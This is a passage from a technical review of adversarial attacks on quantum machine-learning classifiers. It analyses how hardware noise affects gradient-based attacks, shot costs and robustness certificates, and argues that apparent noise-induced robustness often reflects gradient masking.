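FGSM succeeds at every noise level, while the plain step falls short at p = 0.5 and barely moves the input at p = 0.9. An evaluator who used only the plain step would report that noise had made the classifier robust, even though dividing the step size by 1 − p would restore the attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a similar weakness if its misclassification term comes from the class probabilities. Noise shrinks that term, so the attack may return a perturbation that is too small to cause misclassification unless the attacker raises the weight c.

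Limited numerical precision can stop even a sign-based attack. At 10% noise per layer, 200 layers leave 1 − p at about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A simulator that stores a two-class probability as a 32-bit number then rounds it to exactly 0.5 for every input. An attacker who estimates the gradient from differences between these numbers gets zero, as with Goodfellow's staircase function. (The simulated classifier can't choose a label either.)

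With more than two classes, the direction of the loss gradient can change. Many classifiers use one expectation value sₖ per class as its score and convert the scores into weights qₖ with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to exp(sₖ). With the usual cross-entropy loss and correct class y, the gradient is

∇L = Σ qₖ(∇sₖ − ∇s_y), summed over the wrong classes k.

Noise multiplies every score by 1 − p, which makes the classes' weights in the gradient more equal and can change the gradient's direction. For example, suppose two wrong classes have scores of 0.4 and −0.6. Without noise, the first has 2.7 times the weight of the second, but at p = 0.9 it has only 1.1 times the weight. If brightening a pixel raises the first class's score at rate 1 and lowers the second's at rate 2, a noise-free attack brightens the pixel. Once p exceeds about 0.31, the same attack darkens it, which lowers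 the score of the wrong class that had the higher score.

This is a flaw in the attack, since the boundary has not moved. The attacker can correct it by dividing the scores by 1 − p before the softmax, or by following the gradient of the difference between the correct class's score and that of one wrong class at a time.

### What the noise costs each side in shots

On a real machine, both the attacker and the defender must estimate these smaller numbers from a finite number of shots. The parameter-shift rule still gives the attacker the correct derivative of the noisy output, as *A variational toolbox for quantum multi-parameter estimation* (2020) confirms for a broad class of noisy circuits. But the gradient's length falls from g to (1 − p)g. In the formula for the angle between the estimated and true gradients, the number of shots s appears only in the product sg². To keep the same angle,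 the attacker therefore needs about 1/(1 − p)² times as many shots, or 4 times as many at p = 0.5 and 100 times as many at p = 0.9.

This factor is a lower estimate, because noise also makes the individual shots more random. *Q-ShiftDP* (2026), a method for private training, uses this extra variance to reduce the artificial noise it has to add. The correction is small if the noise-free expectation values are already close to zero.

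The defender faces the same factor. Let ξ be the lead of the top class over the runner-up in the noise-free circuit. Proposition 1 of Du and colleagues puts the number of shots needed to get the right label with probability β at about

N ≈ ln(2/(1 − β)) / (8ξ²(1 − p)²).

The proof sketch gives the noisy lead as pξ, but by the paper's formula for ỹₖ it is (1 − p)ξ, and the final result uses this correct factor. The constant in that result is still too small, because the proof allows each estimate an error of twice the noisy lead. To keep the classes in order, each estimate should be accurate to within half the lead. Correcting this multiplies N by 16 but does not change how N depends on p.

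The table gives both shot counts for the one-qubit classifier at x = 0.70. Each is the approximate number of shots needed to be right 95% of the time, and the attacker divides theirs between the two shifted circuits.

| p | 1/(1 − p)² | Defender: correct label | Attacker: correct sign of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 370 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 9,400 | 280 |

The number of shots the attacker needs grows slightly faster than the factor predicts because the measurement outcomes at the shifted settings were almost certain without noise. Even so, at p = 0.9 the attacker needs only about 3% as many shots as the defender.

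Clean accuracy falls if the defender does not take the extra shots. *Hierarchical quantum classifiers* (2018) reports an early simulation on iris data in which accuracy fell as depolarizing noise increased, though it stayed above 95% up to a noise strength of 0.07. LaRose and Coyle attribute such a drop entirely to the finite number of shots, which is correct if the noise is global. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, likewise concludes that more measurements can undo all the effects of depolarizing noise on accuracy.

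With few shots, noise can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Liu shows that if a two-class classifier decides from a single shot, noise changes its accuracy from A to (1 − p)A + p/2. The same formula applies to attacked inputs. Suppose the noise-free accuracy is 90% on clean inputs and 10% on attacked ones. These become 70% and 30% at p = 0.5, and 54% and 46% at p = 0.9. Robust accuracy more than quadruples only because the classifier is now close to guessing.

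A simulation by Du and colleagues may show a milder form of this effect. They attacked their two-class iris classifier with 50 steps of iterated FGSM, using 300 shots. Without noise, accuracy fell to zero at a Euclidean limit of 0.4. At p = 0.5, some accuracy remained at a limit of 0.4 but none at 0.5. At p = 0.8, some remained at a limit of 0.5. With exact probabilities, the attack would have produced the same inputs and labels at every noise level, so the surviving accuracy, which they present as increased robustness, must come from shot noise, either in the labels or in the attacker's gradients.

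The same factor of 100 adds more machine time for the attacker, who already needs more shots. For the 784-pixel classifier of the previous section, it would increase the time per adversarial image from 15 hours to about two months, while a classification that took 100 shots would take 10,000, or one second. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who has to use the parameter-shift rule on the noisy machine. But the ratio between the attacker's shots and the defender's stays the same, and the defender needs the extra shots for every input, attacked or not.

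Attackers can also use the methods described earlier that need fewer shots. Measuring all the pixels together requires running the trained layers forward and then backward, so if most of the noise arises in those layers, the signal shrinks by a factor of about (1 − p)² and the number of shots grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − p)⁴. At p = 0.9, this means 10,000 times as many shots, but the total is still around a hundred times smaller than with the parameter-shift rule.

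The noise does not hinder an attacker who can simulate the circuit. They can simulate it without noise, which gives them a perfect surrogate because the noise-free circuit has the same adversarial examples. The defender, who runs the real machine, needs 100 times more shots at p = 0.9 than it would without noise to get reliable labels.

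## What robustness certificates based on noise prove

A defender can try to prove a certified radius, a distance from the input within which no perturbation changes the label, instead of relying on failed attacks as evidence of robustness. The proof starts from the clean input's class probabilities and uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the radius. If the proof is correct, even attacks not yet invented will fail within that radius.

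The two one-qubit classifiers that withstood FGSM in the first section show the difference. At x = 0.70, the sign-only version is 0.085 from its boundary, so no valid certificate for it can exceed that distance. A certificate for the version with the shifted boundary can reach 0.185, enough to cover every perturbation within the attacker's limit of 0.10.

A certificate doesn't show what makes a classifier robust. Du and colleagues proved a valid certificate whose radius grows with depolarizing noise, but their conclusion that noise protects the classifier doesn't follow from it.

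### From noise to a privacy guarantee

The certificate measures perturbations by the trace distance between two quantum states,

T(ρ, ρ′) = ½ Tr|ρ − ρ′|.

The trace distance between two states is the largest difference in the probability of an outcome that any measurement can show between them. It is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that a measurement can always tell apart. No circuit, noisy or not, can increase it. In the one-qubit classifier, the states for inputs x and x + δ have trace distance sin δ (for δ up to π/2), which is close to δ when δ is small.

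The other ingredient is differential privacy, which comes from data protection. An algorithm has this property if a small change in its input hardly changes the probabilities of its outputs. In the quantum version, which Du and colleagues take from Zhou and Ying, every outcome probability P must satisfy

P(ρ′) ≤ e^ε · P(ρ)

for all states ρ and ρ′ within trace distance t of each other. (This ε is a privacy parameter, not the perturbation limit of the earlier sections.)

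Depolarizing noise provides such a guarantee because it keeps every probability away from zero. With two classes, each noisy probability is at least p/2. A perturbation of size t changes a noise-free probability by at most t and a noisy one by at most (1 − p)t. The ratio of the noisy probabilities before and after the attack is therefore at most 1 + 2(1 − p)t/p. The general formula is

ε = ln(1 + D(1 − p)t/p),

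where D is now the dimension of the part of the register that the classifier measures. It is 2 if a single qubit gives the label, and 2ⁿ for the kernel classifier that reads all n qubits.

Now suppose the top class C has noisy probability ỹ_C on the clean input and the runner-up has ỹₖ. The attack can divide the first by at most e^ε and multiply the second by at most e^ε. If

ỹ_C > e^(2ε) · ỹₖ,

the order survives, and every state within distance t keeps the label C. This is Theorem 1 of Du and colleagues. Writing B for the ratio ỹ_C/ỹₖ and solving for t gives the certified distance:

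t = p/((1 − p)D) · (√B − 1).

For a two-class circuit with D = 2 and noise-free probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the noisy probabilities at p = 0.5 are 0.7 and 0.3, so B is 2.33 and t is 0.26. For the same circuit, t is 0.08 at p = 0.1 and 0.38 at p = 0.9, and it approaches 0.4 as p approaches 1.

### The same distance without the noise

The limit of 0.4 is half the noise-free margin of 0.9 − 0.1, and a shorter argument reaches it with no noise at all. A perturbation of trace distance t can lower the top probability by at most t and raise the runner-up's by at most t. The label is therefore safe as long as

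t < (y_C − yₖ)/2.

*Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2020) states this as a lemma. Balanced depolarizing noise doesn't change the label of any input, so the guarantee of 0.4 also holds for the noisy classifier at every p below 1.

This comparison follows from Du and colleagues' results, although they do not make it. Their theorem covers the noise-free label as well as the noisy one, so the distance of 0.38 at p = 0.9 is also a certificate for the circuit without noise. When D equals the number of classes, the privacy certificate cannot exceed half the noise-free margin, because √B − 1 is at most (B − 1)/2 and the runner-up's noisy probability is at least p/D. More noise brings the certificate closer to a distance that was already safe without noise, but it does not make the classifier more robust.

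The iris example from Du and colleagues shows that the privacy argument can certify much less than the elementary one. For the test flower from the previous section (58.92% without noise), half the margin is 0.089. By the formula above, the privacy certificate covers only 0.010 at p = 0.1 and 0.047 at p = 0.5. Du and colleagues' theorem certified a distance of 0.02 at p = 0.5, but neither 0.02 at p = 0.1 nor 0.2 at p = 0.5. In simulation, their attack changed the label only at distance 0.2. They say their method can guarantee nothing in the p = 0.1 case, yet the elementary argument covers it, since 0.02 is well below 0.089.

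Noise also raises the number of shots needed for a certificate. Theorem 2 of Du and colleagues accounts for finite sampling by requiring the ratio condition to hold even after shifting each estimated probability by its statistical error in the unfavorable direction. For this flower, certifying a distance of 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 shots at p = 0.5 and about 41,000 at p = 0.9. Using the elementary bound on the noise-free circuit, with the same error formula, takes about 400 shots.

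Du and colleagues also claim an advantage over classical defenses, because their bound does not depend on the circuit. The certified radius of a classical network with added Laplace noise depends on the network's sensitivity, the largest rate at which its output changes with its input, and this is often intractable to compute. The advantage is real, but it exists because no circuit can increase the trace distance, so the elementary bound has it too.

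### Certificates that start from the measured probabilities

Weber and colleagues find a better certificate than half the margin by treating the classifier as a statistical test that decides whether it received the clean state or the attacked one. If the top class has probability q on the clean state, this test is wrong about the clean state with probability 1 − q. Quantum theory sets a minimum on how often any test with that error rate mistakes the attacked state for the clean one. If the minimum is above one half, no classifier with these probabilities can label the attacked state differently.

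For two classes the condition becomes

F > ½ + √(q(1 − q)),

where F is the fidelity between the clean and the attacked state. With q = 0.9, F must exceed 0.8. For pure states (states with no randomness of their own) this corresponds to a trace distance of 0.447, somewhat more than 0.4. The condition is tight in the sense that, for any attacked state outside it, some classifier has the same probabilities on the clean input and mislabels the attacked one. For the one-qubit classifier at x = 0.70, it gives a radius of 0.0854, exactly the distance to the boundary. A different classifier with the same probabilities could be more robust than its certificate.

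Weber and colleagues stress that this certificate needs no added noise. A quantum classifier's measurements are random, so it already has probabilities to compare. A deterministic classical network has none, so a test of this kind works only after a defender adds noise to the input.

They add that depolarizing noise can enhance the bound. Their formulas give larger radii for larger p if the *noisy* probability stays the same, but this compares different classifiers. Suppose the noisy top probability is 0.7. The elementary bound, corrected for noise, gives a radius of 0.22 at p = 0.1 and 0.40 at p = 0.5. The corresponding noise-free probabilities are 0.72 and 0.90, so the second classifier was already more robust without noise.

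Guan and Ying (2026), in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, review a certificate that uses only the measured probabilities and requires no noise model. The label is safe as long as the infidelity, 1 − F, stays below

½(√q₁ − √q₂)²,

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. For two classes without noise, this is the same condition as the one from hypothesis testing. The table applies all four certificates to the circuit with noise-free probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with every result converted to a trace distance for pure states. The column for hypothesis testing with known noise uses a formula that Weber and colleagues derived for a single qubit.

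| p | Differential privacy | Half the noise-free margin | Hypothesis testing, noise known | Measured probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

All of these certificates are valid, and the decision boundary is the same in every row. The privacy certificate grows with the noise, while the certificate based only on measured probabilities shrinks by a factor of eleven. It shrinks because a defender who knows nothing about the noise has to take probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46 as a sign that the boundary is close.

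A defender who knows the full circuit can compute the exact radius instead of a bound. Guan and Ying formulate this as a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves reliably. The solution is the closest state at which another class is as probable as the correct one. Under balanced depolarizing noise, the exact radius is the same at every p below 1 because the noise doesn't move the decision boundary. The computing time grows as the 6.5th power of the dimension, or about 2⁶⁵ steps for ten qubits, so the method is practical only for small circuits. If the attacker is limited to pure states, the problem becomes NP-hard in general.

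Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, tested the probability-based certificate on 20 qubits of a 72-qubit chip. One classifier distinguished handwritten Qs from Ts, and the other excited from unexcited 20-qubit cluster states, a type of entangled state. For ten inputs per task, they compared the certified infidelity with the infidelity at which an attack changed the label. The attack was a version of FGSM that perturbs only the features with the largest gradients. In both tasks, the infidelity at which the label changed was on average only about 0.003 above the certified value.

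This small gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues measured the infidelity on the output qubit, whereas the certificate concerns the input state. A circuit can make two states more alike but not less, so the attack may have changed the input much more than it changed the output qubit. The experiment therefore supports the certificate for the output qubit, but does not establish how close the certified distance is to the true distance at the input.

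Guan and Ying also report that retraining on adversarial examples in this experiment raised the average certified infidelity by a factor of 4.2 on the letters and 4.7 on the cluster states. These averages cover only the fifth of the inputs with the lowest certificates. Unlike depolarizing noise, retraining changes the circuit and can move the boundary.

### Noise that does move the boundary

Randomized smoothing is a classical defense that classifies many copies of an input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent label. This creates a new classifier whose decision at a point depends on how the original classifier labels the points around it.

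The radius comes from the overlap of two bell curves. Shifting the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If the cloud has width σ and the top class has probability q, the shift can lower that probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With two classes, the label is safe while

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(q).

For q = 0.9 the radius is 1.28σ. It applies directly to changes in the data, measured in the Euclidean norm.

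Whether the averaging changes a quantum classifier depends on how the data enter the circuit. In the one-qubit classifier, which uses x once, averaging over Gaussian noise of width σ multiplies the output cos 2x by e^(−2σ²) at every x. Depolarizing noise has the same effect, and the boundary stays at x = 0.785. At x = 0.70 and σ = 0.2, the smoothing certificate is about 0.04, less than half the true distance to the boundary.

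A circuit that uses x several times also has terms that oscillate faster, and averaging suppresses those more. Suppose the output is 0.7 cos 2x + 0.3 cos 8x. With σ = 0.2, the first term keeps 92% of its size and the second only 28%. The boundary moves from x = 0.907 to x = 0.843. An input of class 1 at x = 1.0 is now farther from the boundary, but an input of class 0 at x = 0.75 is closer to it. Smoothing therefore makes this classifier more robust for some inputs and less robust for others.

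Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples Through Quantum Noise*, applied a similar idea to the qubits themselves, rotating each input qubit about the X axis by a random angle. These rotations can change labels, so the paper's first lemma guarantees the original label only if its noise-free probability exceeds (1 + h)ⁿ/2, where h is the upper limit on the noise strength and n is the number of qubits. With three qubits, no input can meet this condition once h exceeds 0.26.

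Their certified trace distance is (√B − 1)bⁿ, where b is the *lower* limit on the noise strength. The factor bⁿ makes this distance tiny. For example, it is 0.002 for three qubits with b = 0.1 and noisy probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their experiments simulated three-qubit classifiers with noise from a 7-qubit IBM device and set b to zero, so the certified distance is also zero. They report that test accuracy changed little under the random rotations, with upper limits of up to 0.39. They report no attacks, so this result concerns only clean accuracy.

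### Combining Gaussian and depolarizing noise

Two papers combine both kinds of noise in hybrid models, which have classical layers as well as a quantum circuit. *Guaranteeing Privacy in Hybrid Quantum Learning through Theoretical Mechanisms* (Ngo, Jeter and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the data and depolarizing noise to the encoded state. *QUPID* (2026) does much the same for a model that detects faults and attacks in power grids.

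Both use a weaker form of privacy that allows an extra error δ, so that P(ρ′) ≤ e^ε P(ρ) + δ. The Gaussian noise supplies the initial values of ε and δ. Ngo and colleagues prove that depolarizing noise then leaves ε unchanged and reduces δ to

δ′ = (1 − p)δ − p(e^ε − 1)/D,

or to zero if this is negative. They write that the smaller δ directly implies stricter certified robustness.

That would be true if the class probabilities stayed the same, but the noise shrinks their differences too. The certificate requires

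ỹ_C > e^(2ε) · ỹₖ + (1 + e^ε)δ′.

(*QUPID* prints e^ε in the first term, but the attack can change both probabilities, so the factor is needed twice.) Substituting the noisy probabilities for K balanced classes and dividing by 1 − p gives the condition without depolarizing noise, plus an extra term on the right of at least

(e^(2ε) − 1) · p/(1 − p) · (1/K − 1/D).

D is at least K, so this term is never negative. By this calculation, which neither paper makes, depolarizing noise never makes an input easier to certify at a fixed ε. At best, the smaller δ exactly offsets the smaller margin.

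Ngo and colleagues have a second theorem, under which ε also falls once the noise passes a threshold. The calculation does not cover that case. In their experiments, the combined method was more robust than Gaussian or other classical noise alone at the same total privacy budget. Depolarizing noise replaces some of the classical noise in that comparison, so the gain could come from adding less noise to the data. It would then reflect the choice of a less harmful noise.

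### From trace distance to pixels

A certificate that corrects for noise can be false if the noise model is wrong. Suppose a defender measures probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and believes that p is 0.5. The privacy formula then gives a certified distance of 0.26. If the machine actually has no noise, some classifiers with these probabilities fail at a distance just above 0.20, so the certificate is false. The certificate based only on measured probabilities avoids this risk, but it still assumes that the machine processes the clean and the attacked input in the same way. Guan and Ying list calibration drift and other changes over time among the open problems.

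A trace distance also has to be converted before it tells a user anything about images. With amplitude encoding, two normalized images at Euclidean distance ℓ have trace distance

T = ℓ√(1 − ℓ²/4).

The trace distance T is at most the Euclidean distance ℓ. Du and colleagues print ℓ²/2 under the root and mistakenly conclude that T is at least ℓ. With the correction, they can treat the certified distance as Euclidean, because every image within Euclidean distance t is also within trace distance t. A certificate of 0.02 therefore covers changes of up to 2% of the image's length as a vector.

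The conversion is harsher if every pixel has its own qubit. Changing each of d pixels by κ radians gives

T = √(1 − cos^(2d) κ),

which is close to κ√d for small changes. For 256 pixels, the distance of 0.447 from the example above covers a change of only about 0.03 per pixel, and a distance of 0.02 covers about 0.001. Du and colleagues point out that their bound for single-qubit readout does not depend on the dimension of the input. In terms of pixels, the dependence returns through the factor √d.

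A change of 0.1 in all 256 pixels corresponds to a trace distance of 0.96. Even if the classifier is completely certain of the clean label, the hypothesis-testing condition guarantees robustness only up to a trace distance of 0.71, or a change of about 0.05 per pixel. Certificates based only on class probabilities and the distance between states therefore cannot cover the 0.1 change. The classifier may still resist it, because an attacker who can change only the pixels cannot reach most of the states the certificate must allow for.

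## Decoherence, gate errors and vanishing gradients

Global depolarizing noise does not move the decision boundary because it affects all qubits and outcomes equally. Most errors on real devices affect individual qubits, and some favor one outcome over the other. Many of these errors shrink the gradient and move the boundary.

### How local noise shrinks the signal

Local depolarizing noise acts on each qubit separately, and its effect is easiest to follow backward from the measurement. Suppose the classifier reads Z on one qubit. Seen from a few layers earlier, this measurement is equivalent to measuring a weighted sum of products of X, Y and Z on several qubits, which physicists call Pauli strings. Each layer of noise multiplies a string by a factor λ for every qubit the string involves. A string that involves w₁ qubits in layer 1, w₂ in layer 2 and so on therefore keeps only the fraction

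λ^(w₁ + w₂ + ··· + w_L)

of its contribution to the output.

In a circuit with 10 qubits, 50 layers and λ = 0.99, a string that involves every qubit in every layer keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its noiseless value. As with global depolarizing noise, the number of shots grows with the inverse square of this fraction, so estimating either the label or the gradient takes about 23,000 times as many shots as it would without noise. A string that stays on one qubit keeps 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, and needs 2.7 times as many.

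Local noise can therefore change the shape of the output as well as its size. For example, the two-term classifier from the previous section has output 0.7 cos 2x + 0.3 cos 8x. If the first term comes from a one-qubit string and the second from a ten-qubit string, the second term almost disappears after 50 layers, and the boundary moves from x = 0.907 to 0.788.

### What each kind of error changes

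The table compares a circuit that has each error with the ideal circuit.

| Error | Length of the gradient | Direction of the gradient | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local depolarizing | Shrinks | Changes if strings shrink unequally | Can move |
| Dephasing | Shrinks, except where only Z matters | Can change | Can move, but not if the noise comes just before the readout |
| Amplitude damping | Shrinks, most for data encoded early | Can change | Moves, in favor of 0 if the noise comes just before the readout |
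| Coherent over-rotation | No general shrinkage | Changes | Moves |
| Crosstalk | Shrinks if random | Mixes features | Can move |
| Readout error | Shrinks | Unchanged with one readout qubit | Moves if 0s and 1s fail at different rates |
| Calibration drift | Varies over time | Varies over time | Varies over time |

Dephasing randomly flips the relative sign of the amplitudes of 0 and 1. This shrinks the X and Y components but doesn't change Z, so dephasing just before a Z measurement has no effect, and *Robust data encodings for quantum classifiers* confirms that it doesn't change the labels. But dephasing in the middle of a circuit can move the decision boundary. In the one-qubit classifier with θ = −0.1, halving the X component between the encoding and the trained rotation moves the boundary from 0.885 to 0.836.

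Amplitude damping is the loss of energy that turns a 1 into a 0. If it happens with probability γ just before readout, the output changes from ⟨Z⟩ to γ + (1 − γ)⟨Z⟩. *Machine learning applications for noisy intermediate-scale quantum computers* (2022) points out that this can change a predicted label from 1 to 0 but not from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.1, the boundary of the original one-qubit classifier moves from 0.785 to 0.841.

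A coherent over-rotation turns a qubit too far by the same proportion every time. It does not make the state more random, so it need not shrink the gradient. If the encoding gate turns 5% too far, the output becomes cos 2.1x and the boundary moves to 0.748. The shifts in the parameter-shift rule are also 5% too long, and the rule returns a slope about 5% too small. Singkanipa and Lidar (2024), in *Beyond unital noise in variational quantum algorithms*, derive the general case, in which an error in a gate's axis adds terms from other rotations to the derivative. With many features, these terms change the gradient's direction, and taking more shots does not remove them. Such errors may explain why the gradients from ibm_boston pointed in a badly wrong direction for a few images.

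Crosstalk occurs when an operation on one qubit disturbs another. *CopyQNN* (2025) lists it among the main noise sources, along with control errors and leakage, in which a qubit leaves the two levels that represent 0 and 1. If encoding pixel 1 also rotates the qubit for pixel 2 by 2% of the same angle, the derivative for pixel 1 includes 2% of the derivative for pixel 2. This is the correct gradient for attacking the machine, but an ideal simulation would omit the extra term.

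Readout errors have a simple formula. If the device reports a 0 as a 1 with probability e₀ and a 1 as a 0 with probability e₁, the measured output is

(1 − e₀ − e₁)⟨Z⟩ + (e₁ − e₀).

Equal error rates shrink the output without moving the decision boundary. With unequal rates of e₀ = 1% and e₁ = 5%, the boundary moves to 0.807, just far enough that the adversarial example at x = 0.80 no longer works.

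All of these errors drift. In *Towards the real-time evolution of gauge-invariant Z2 and U(1) quantum link models* (2021), the same measurement on IBM's Quito processor gave substantially different values over five consecutive days, even after correction for readout error. *Measuring NISQ Gate-Based Qubit Stability* (2022) found drift between days and within a day on another IBM processor, whose gate errors were also larger than the daily calibration reported. Corrections also go out of date. *Quantum readout error mitigation via deep learning* (2021) kept two readout corrections fixed for 11 days and found that the standard one, which uses a matrix of error rates, held up less well than one that uses a neural network.

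IBM recalibrates its machines hourly and daily, according to *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025). The 15-hour attack on the 784-pixel classifier would span many recalibrations, so the gradient components it estimates would come from slightly different classifiers.

### When a simulated attack misses the machine's boundary

An attacker who computes adversarial examples on an ideal simulator targets the ideal decision boundary. The table shows four inputs to the original one-qubit classifier, run on a machine with 10% amplitude damping before readout. The attacker can change x by at most 0.10.

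| Input | Correct label | Distance to the simulated boundary | Distance to the machine's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.141 |
| 0.76 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.035 | Already mislabeled |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.115 | 0.059 |

An attacker who looks for the smallest change that works in simulation will stop just past 0.785 when starting from either 0.70 or 0.76, and the machine still labels both results 0. The machine really is robust within the limit at 0.70, but at 0.76 a change of 0.081 would fool it. At 0.90 the machine is also vulnerable, but the simulated attack finds nothing within the limit.

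The missed attacks therefore measure the disagreement between the simulator and the machine. Damping makes class 0 inputs safer and class 1 inputs easier to attack, and it causes an error at 0.82 even without an attack. If the defender corrects this error by raising the threshold for label 0 from 0 to 0.1, the boundary returns to 0.785 and the simulated attacks work again.

The attacker can also easily correct the simulated boundary by adding the damping to the simulation. Even without a noise model, the attacker can use the full perturbation limit instead of stopping at the simulated boundary, which moves 0.76 to 0.86 and fools the machine.

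### Noise-induced barren plateaus

Researchers who train quantum circuits have studied vanishing gradients in detail, because training on quantum hardware needs gradients, just as an attack does. Wang, Fontana and colleagues (2020) proved in *Noise-induced barren plateaus in variational quantum algorithms* that noise alone can create a barren plateau.

Their circuit has n qubits and L layers, with noise on every qubit before and after each layer. The noise multiplies X, Y and Z by factors strictly between −1 and 1. Let q be the square root of the largest factor, ignoring signs. For a classifier that reads out Z on one qubit and uses ordinary rotation gates, their theorem becomes

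|∂f/∂θ| ≤ 1.18 · √n · q^(L+1).

This bound holds for every rotation angle θ, in every layer and at every setting of the circuit. If the number of layers grows at least in proportion to the number of qubits, the bound falls exponentially with the number of qubits, however weak the noise is. Adding correlated random errors, or coherent errors across several qubits, does not change this scaling. Symmetric readout errors multiply the bound by a further factor below 1 for each qubit in the measured observable.

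The theorem describes what happens as circuits grow and can be uninformative about a particular small one. For 10 qubits, 50 layers and a factor of 0.99, the bound is 2.9, although no derivative of this output can exceed 1. The bound falls below 0.01 only after nearly 1,200 layers. It is this loose partly because it also covers circuits whose signal stays on a single qubit.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect on ibmq_montreal, a 27-qubit IBM processor, with circuits that had one layer fewer than qubits. The average derivative fell roughly exponentially with the number of qubits until, at about nine qubits, it was hidden by the shot noise from 8,192 shots. Without device noise, the decline was slower than exponential.

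Dividing the output by its known shrinkage restores the gradient's size. *Restoring quantum neural network trainability through reusable calibration* (2026) models the noisy outputs as the ideal ones multiplied by a contraction, plus random fluctuations, and learns from calibration how to undo the contraction. This can correct an attacker's step size, but enlarging a gradient also enlarges its statistical error, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the attacker still needs as many shots as before.

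Barren plateaus also occur without noise, in deep circuits with randomly chosen angles. The variance of the gradient over these random settings falls exponentially with the number of qubits, but the landscape can still contain narrow, steep valleys. Choosing better starting angles, training layer by layer or measuring only a few qubits can help avoid such plateaus. These methods don't solve plateaus caused by noise, because noise flattens the whole landscape.

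An attacker faces a trained circuit, so a theorem about random angles does not establish how large its gradients are. Li and colleagues measured shrinking gradients in simulations without device noise, which would shrink the gradients further.

### From trained angles to input data

The theorem of Wang and colleagues is about training, but it bounds the derivative with respect to a gate's angle, whether that angle is a trained parameter or encodes input data. If a pixel enters the circuit as a rotation angle, the same bound applies to its component of the input gradient. If the pixel sets several angles, its component is the sum of the derivatives with respect to those angles, each multiplied by any trained weight on the pixel.

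*Exponential concentration in quantum kernel methods* (2022) shows the same effect in the encoded data. Its circuits encode the data in L layers, with random X, Y and Z errors before and after each layer. Every encoded state approaches the completely random state exponentially in L. This makes it hard to distinguish not only an adversarial image from the original, but also a handwritten 1 from a 9.

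Amplitude encoding stores pixels in the input state rather than in gate angles, so the derivative bound does not apply directly. But Wang and colleagues also prove that the output comes exponentially close to its value for the completely random state. This holds for any input state, including amplitude-encoded ones.

A plateau of this kind therefore hurts the defender too, both in reading labels and in training, because anyone who trains the circuit on the same machine has to measure derivatives that the noise has shrunk. Training in a classical simulation avoids this problem, but an attacker could use the same simulation.

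### Amplitude damping and the layers that still matter

Amplitude damping violates the theorem's assumptions. It keeps pulling qubits toward 0, so the state never becomes completely random and some gradients do not vanish.

In *Experimental demonstration of the absence of noise-induced barren plateaus*, Schmitt, Ekstrøm and colleagues (2026) measured gradients on IBM processors with 8 to 102 qubits. The average length of the gradient fell quickly, then leveled off once the circuits ran for about 180 to 260 microseconds. With 102 qubits, it stayed level up to 630 microseconds. In an 8-qubit simulation, the gradient also leveled off under combined damping and dephasing, but it kept falling exponentially under depolarizing noise. The 20% of qubits with the shortest lifetimes seemed to determine when the leveling began, so a device's average qubit lifetime can be misleading.

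These gradients are derivatives with respect to the circuit's adjustable angles, and they don't imply that the input gradient survives. Singkanipa and Lidar provide a way to see why. They write the quantum state as a vector v. For the kind of noise they study, each noisy layer rotates and shrinks this vector and then adds a shift c, so that v becomes Ωv + c. After L layers,

v_L = Ω_L ··· Ω₁v₀ + d_L,

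where d_L collects all the shifts. Data encoded before the first layer appear only in v₀, which every layer shrinks. The shifts from the last layers shrink very little, and they still depend on the late gates. Those gates therefore keep a measurable gradient after the circuit has almost forgotten its input.

Mele, Angrisani and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-induced shallow circuits and the absence of barren plateaus*, prove that in random circuits with damping on each qubit, the variance of the derivative for a gate in layer k of L falls exponentially with L − k, its distance from the end. They also bound the typical difference in output between two input states. With 10% damping per layer, this difference is at most 0.07 after 50 layers, while the largest possible difference is 2.

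The results hold on average over random gates, and specially designed circuits can be exceptions. Mele and colleagues describe a three-qubit circuit that distinguishes two particular inputs perfectly under dephasing, no matter how many layers it has. The placement of the noise also matters. *Emergence of noise-induced barren plateaus in arbitrary layered noise models* (Schumann, 2023) derives plateaus for arbitrary noise, including damping, when each layer as a whole acts as a random transformation of all the qubits. Mele and colleagues instead assume random two-qubit gates with noise after each one, which they consider more realistic.

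Damping's effect on an attacker depends on where the data enter the circuit. If all the pixels enter at the start of a deep circuit, damping can erase their gradients even though training gradients remain. If some pixels enter in the last layers, their gradients survive and the label depends mostly on them, so the attacker loses little by changing only those pixels. A circuit whose early layers no longer matter is also easier to simulate classically.

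### Hiding the gradient with a secret encoder

Gong, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings*, create vanishing gradients on purpose. Alice sends a quantum state to Bob, who classifies it, and an attacker, Eve, can alter the state on the way. Alice and Bob share a codebook of random transformations. Alice applies one, E, before sending the state, and Bob reverses it before classifying the state. Without an attack, the two steps cancel and accuracy is unaffected. If Eve applies an operation U in between, the classifier receives the original state changed by E†UE, where E† is the inverse of E. The scheme assumes that Eve may know the whole classifier but not which transformation Alice chose.

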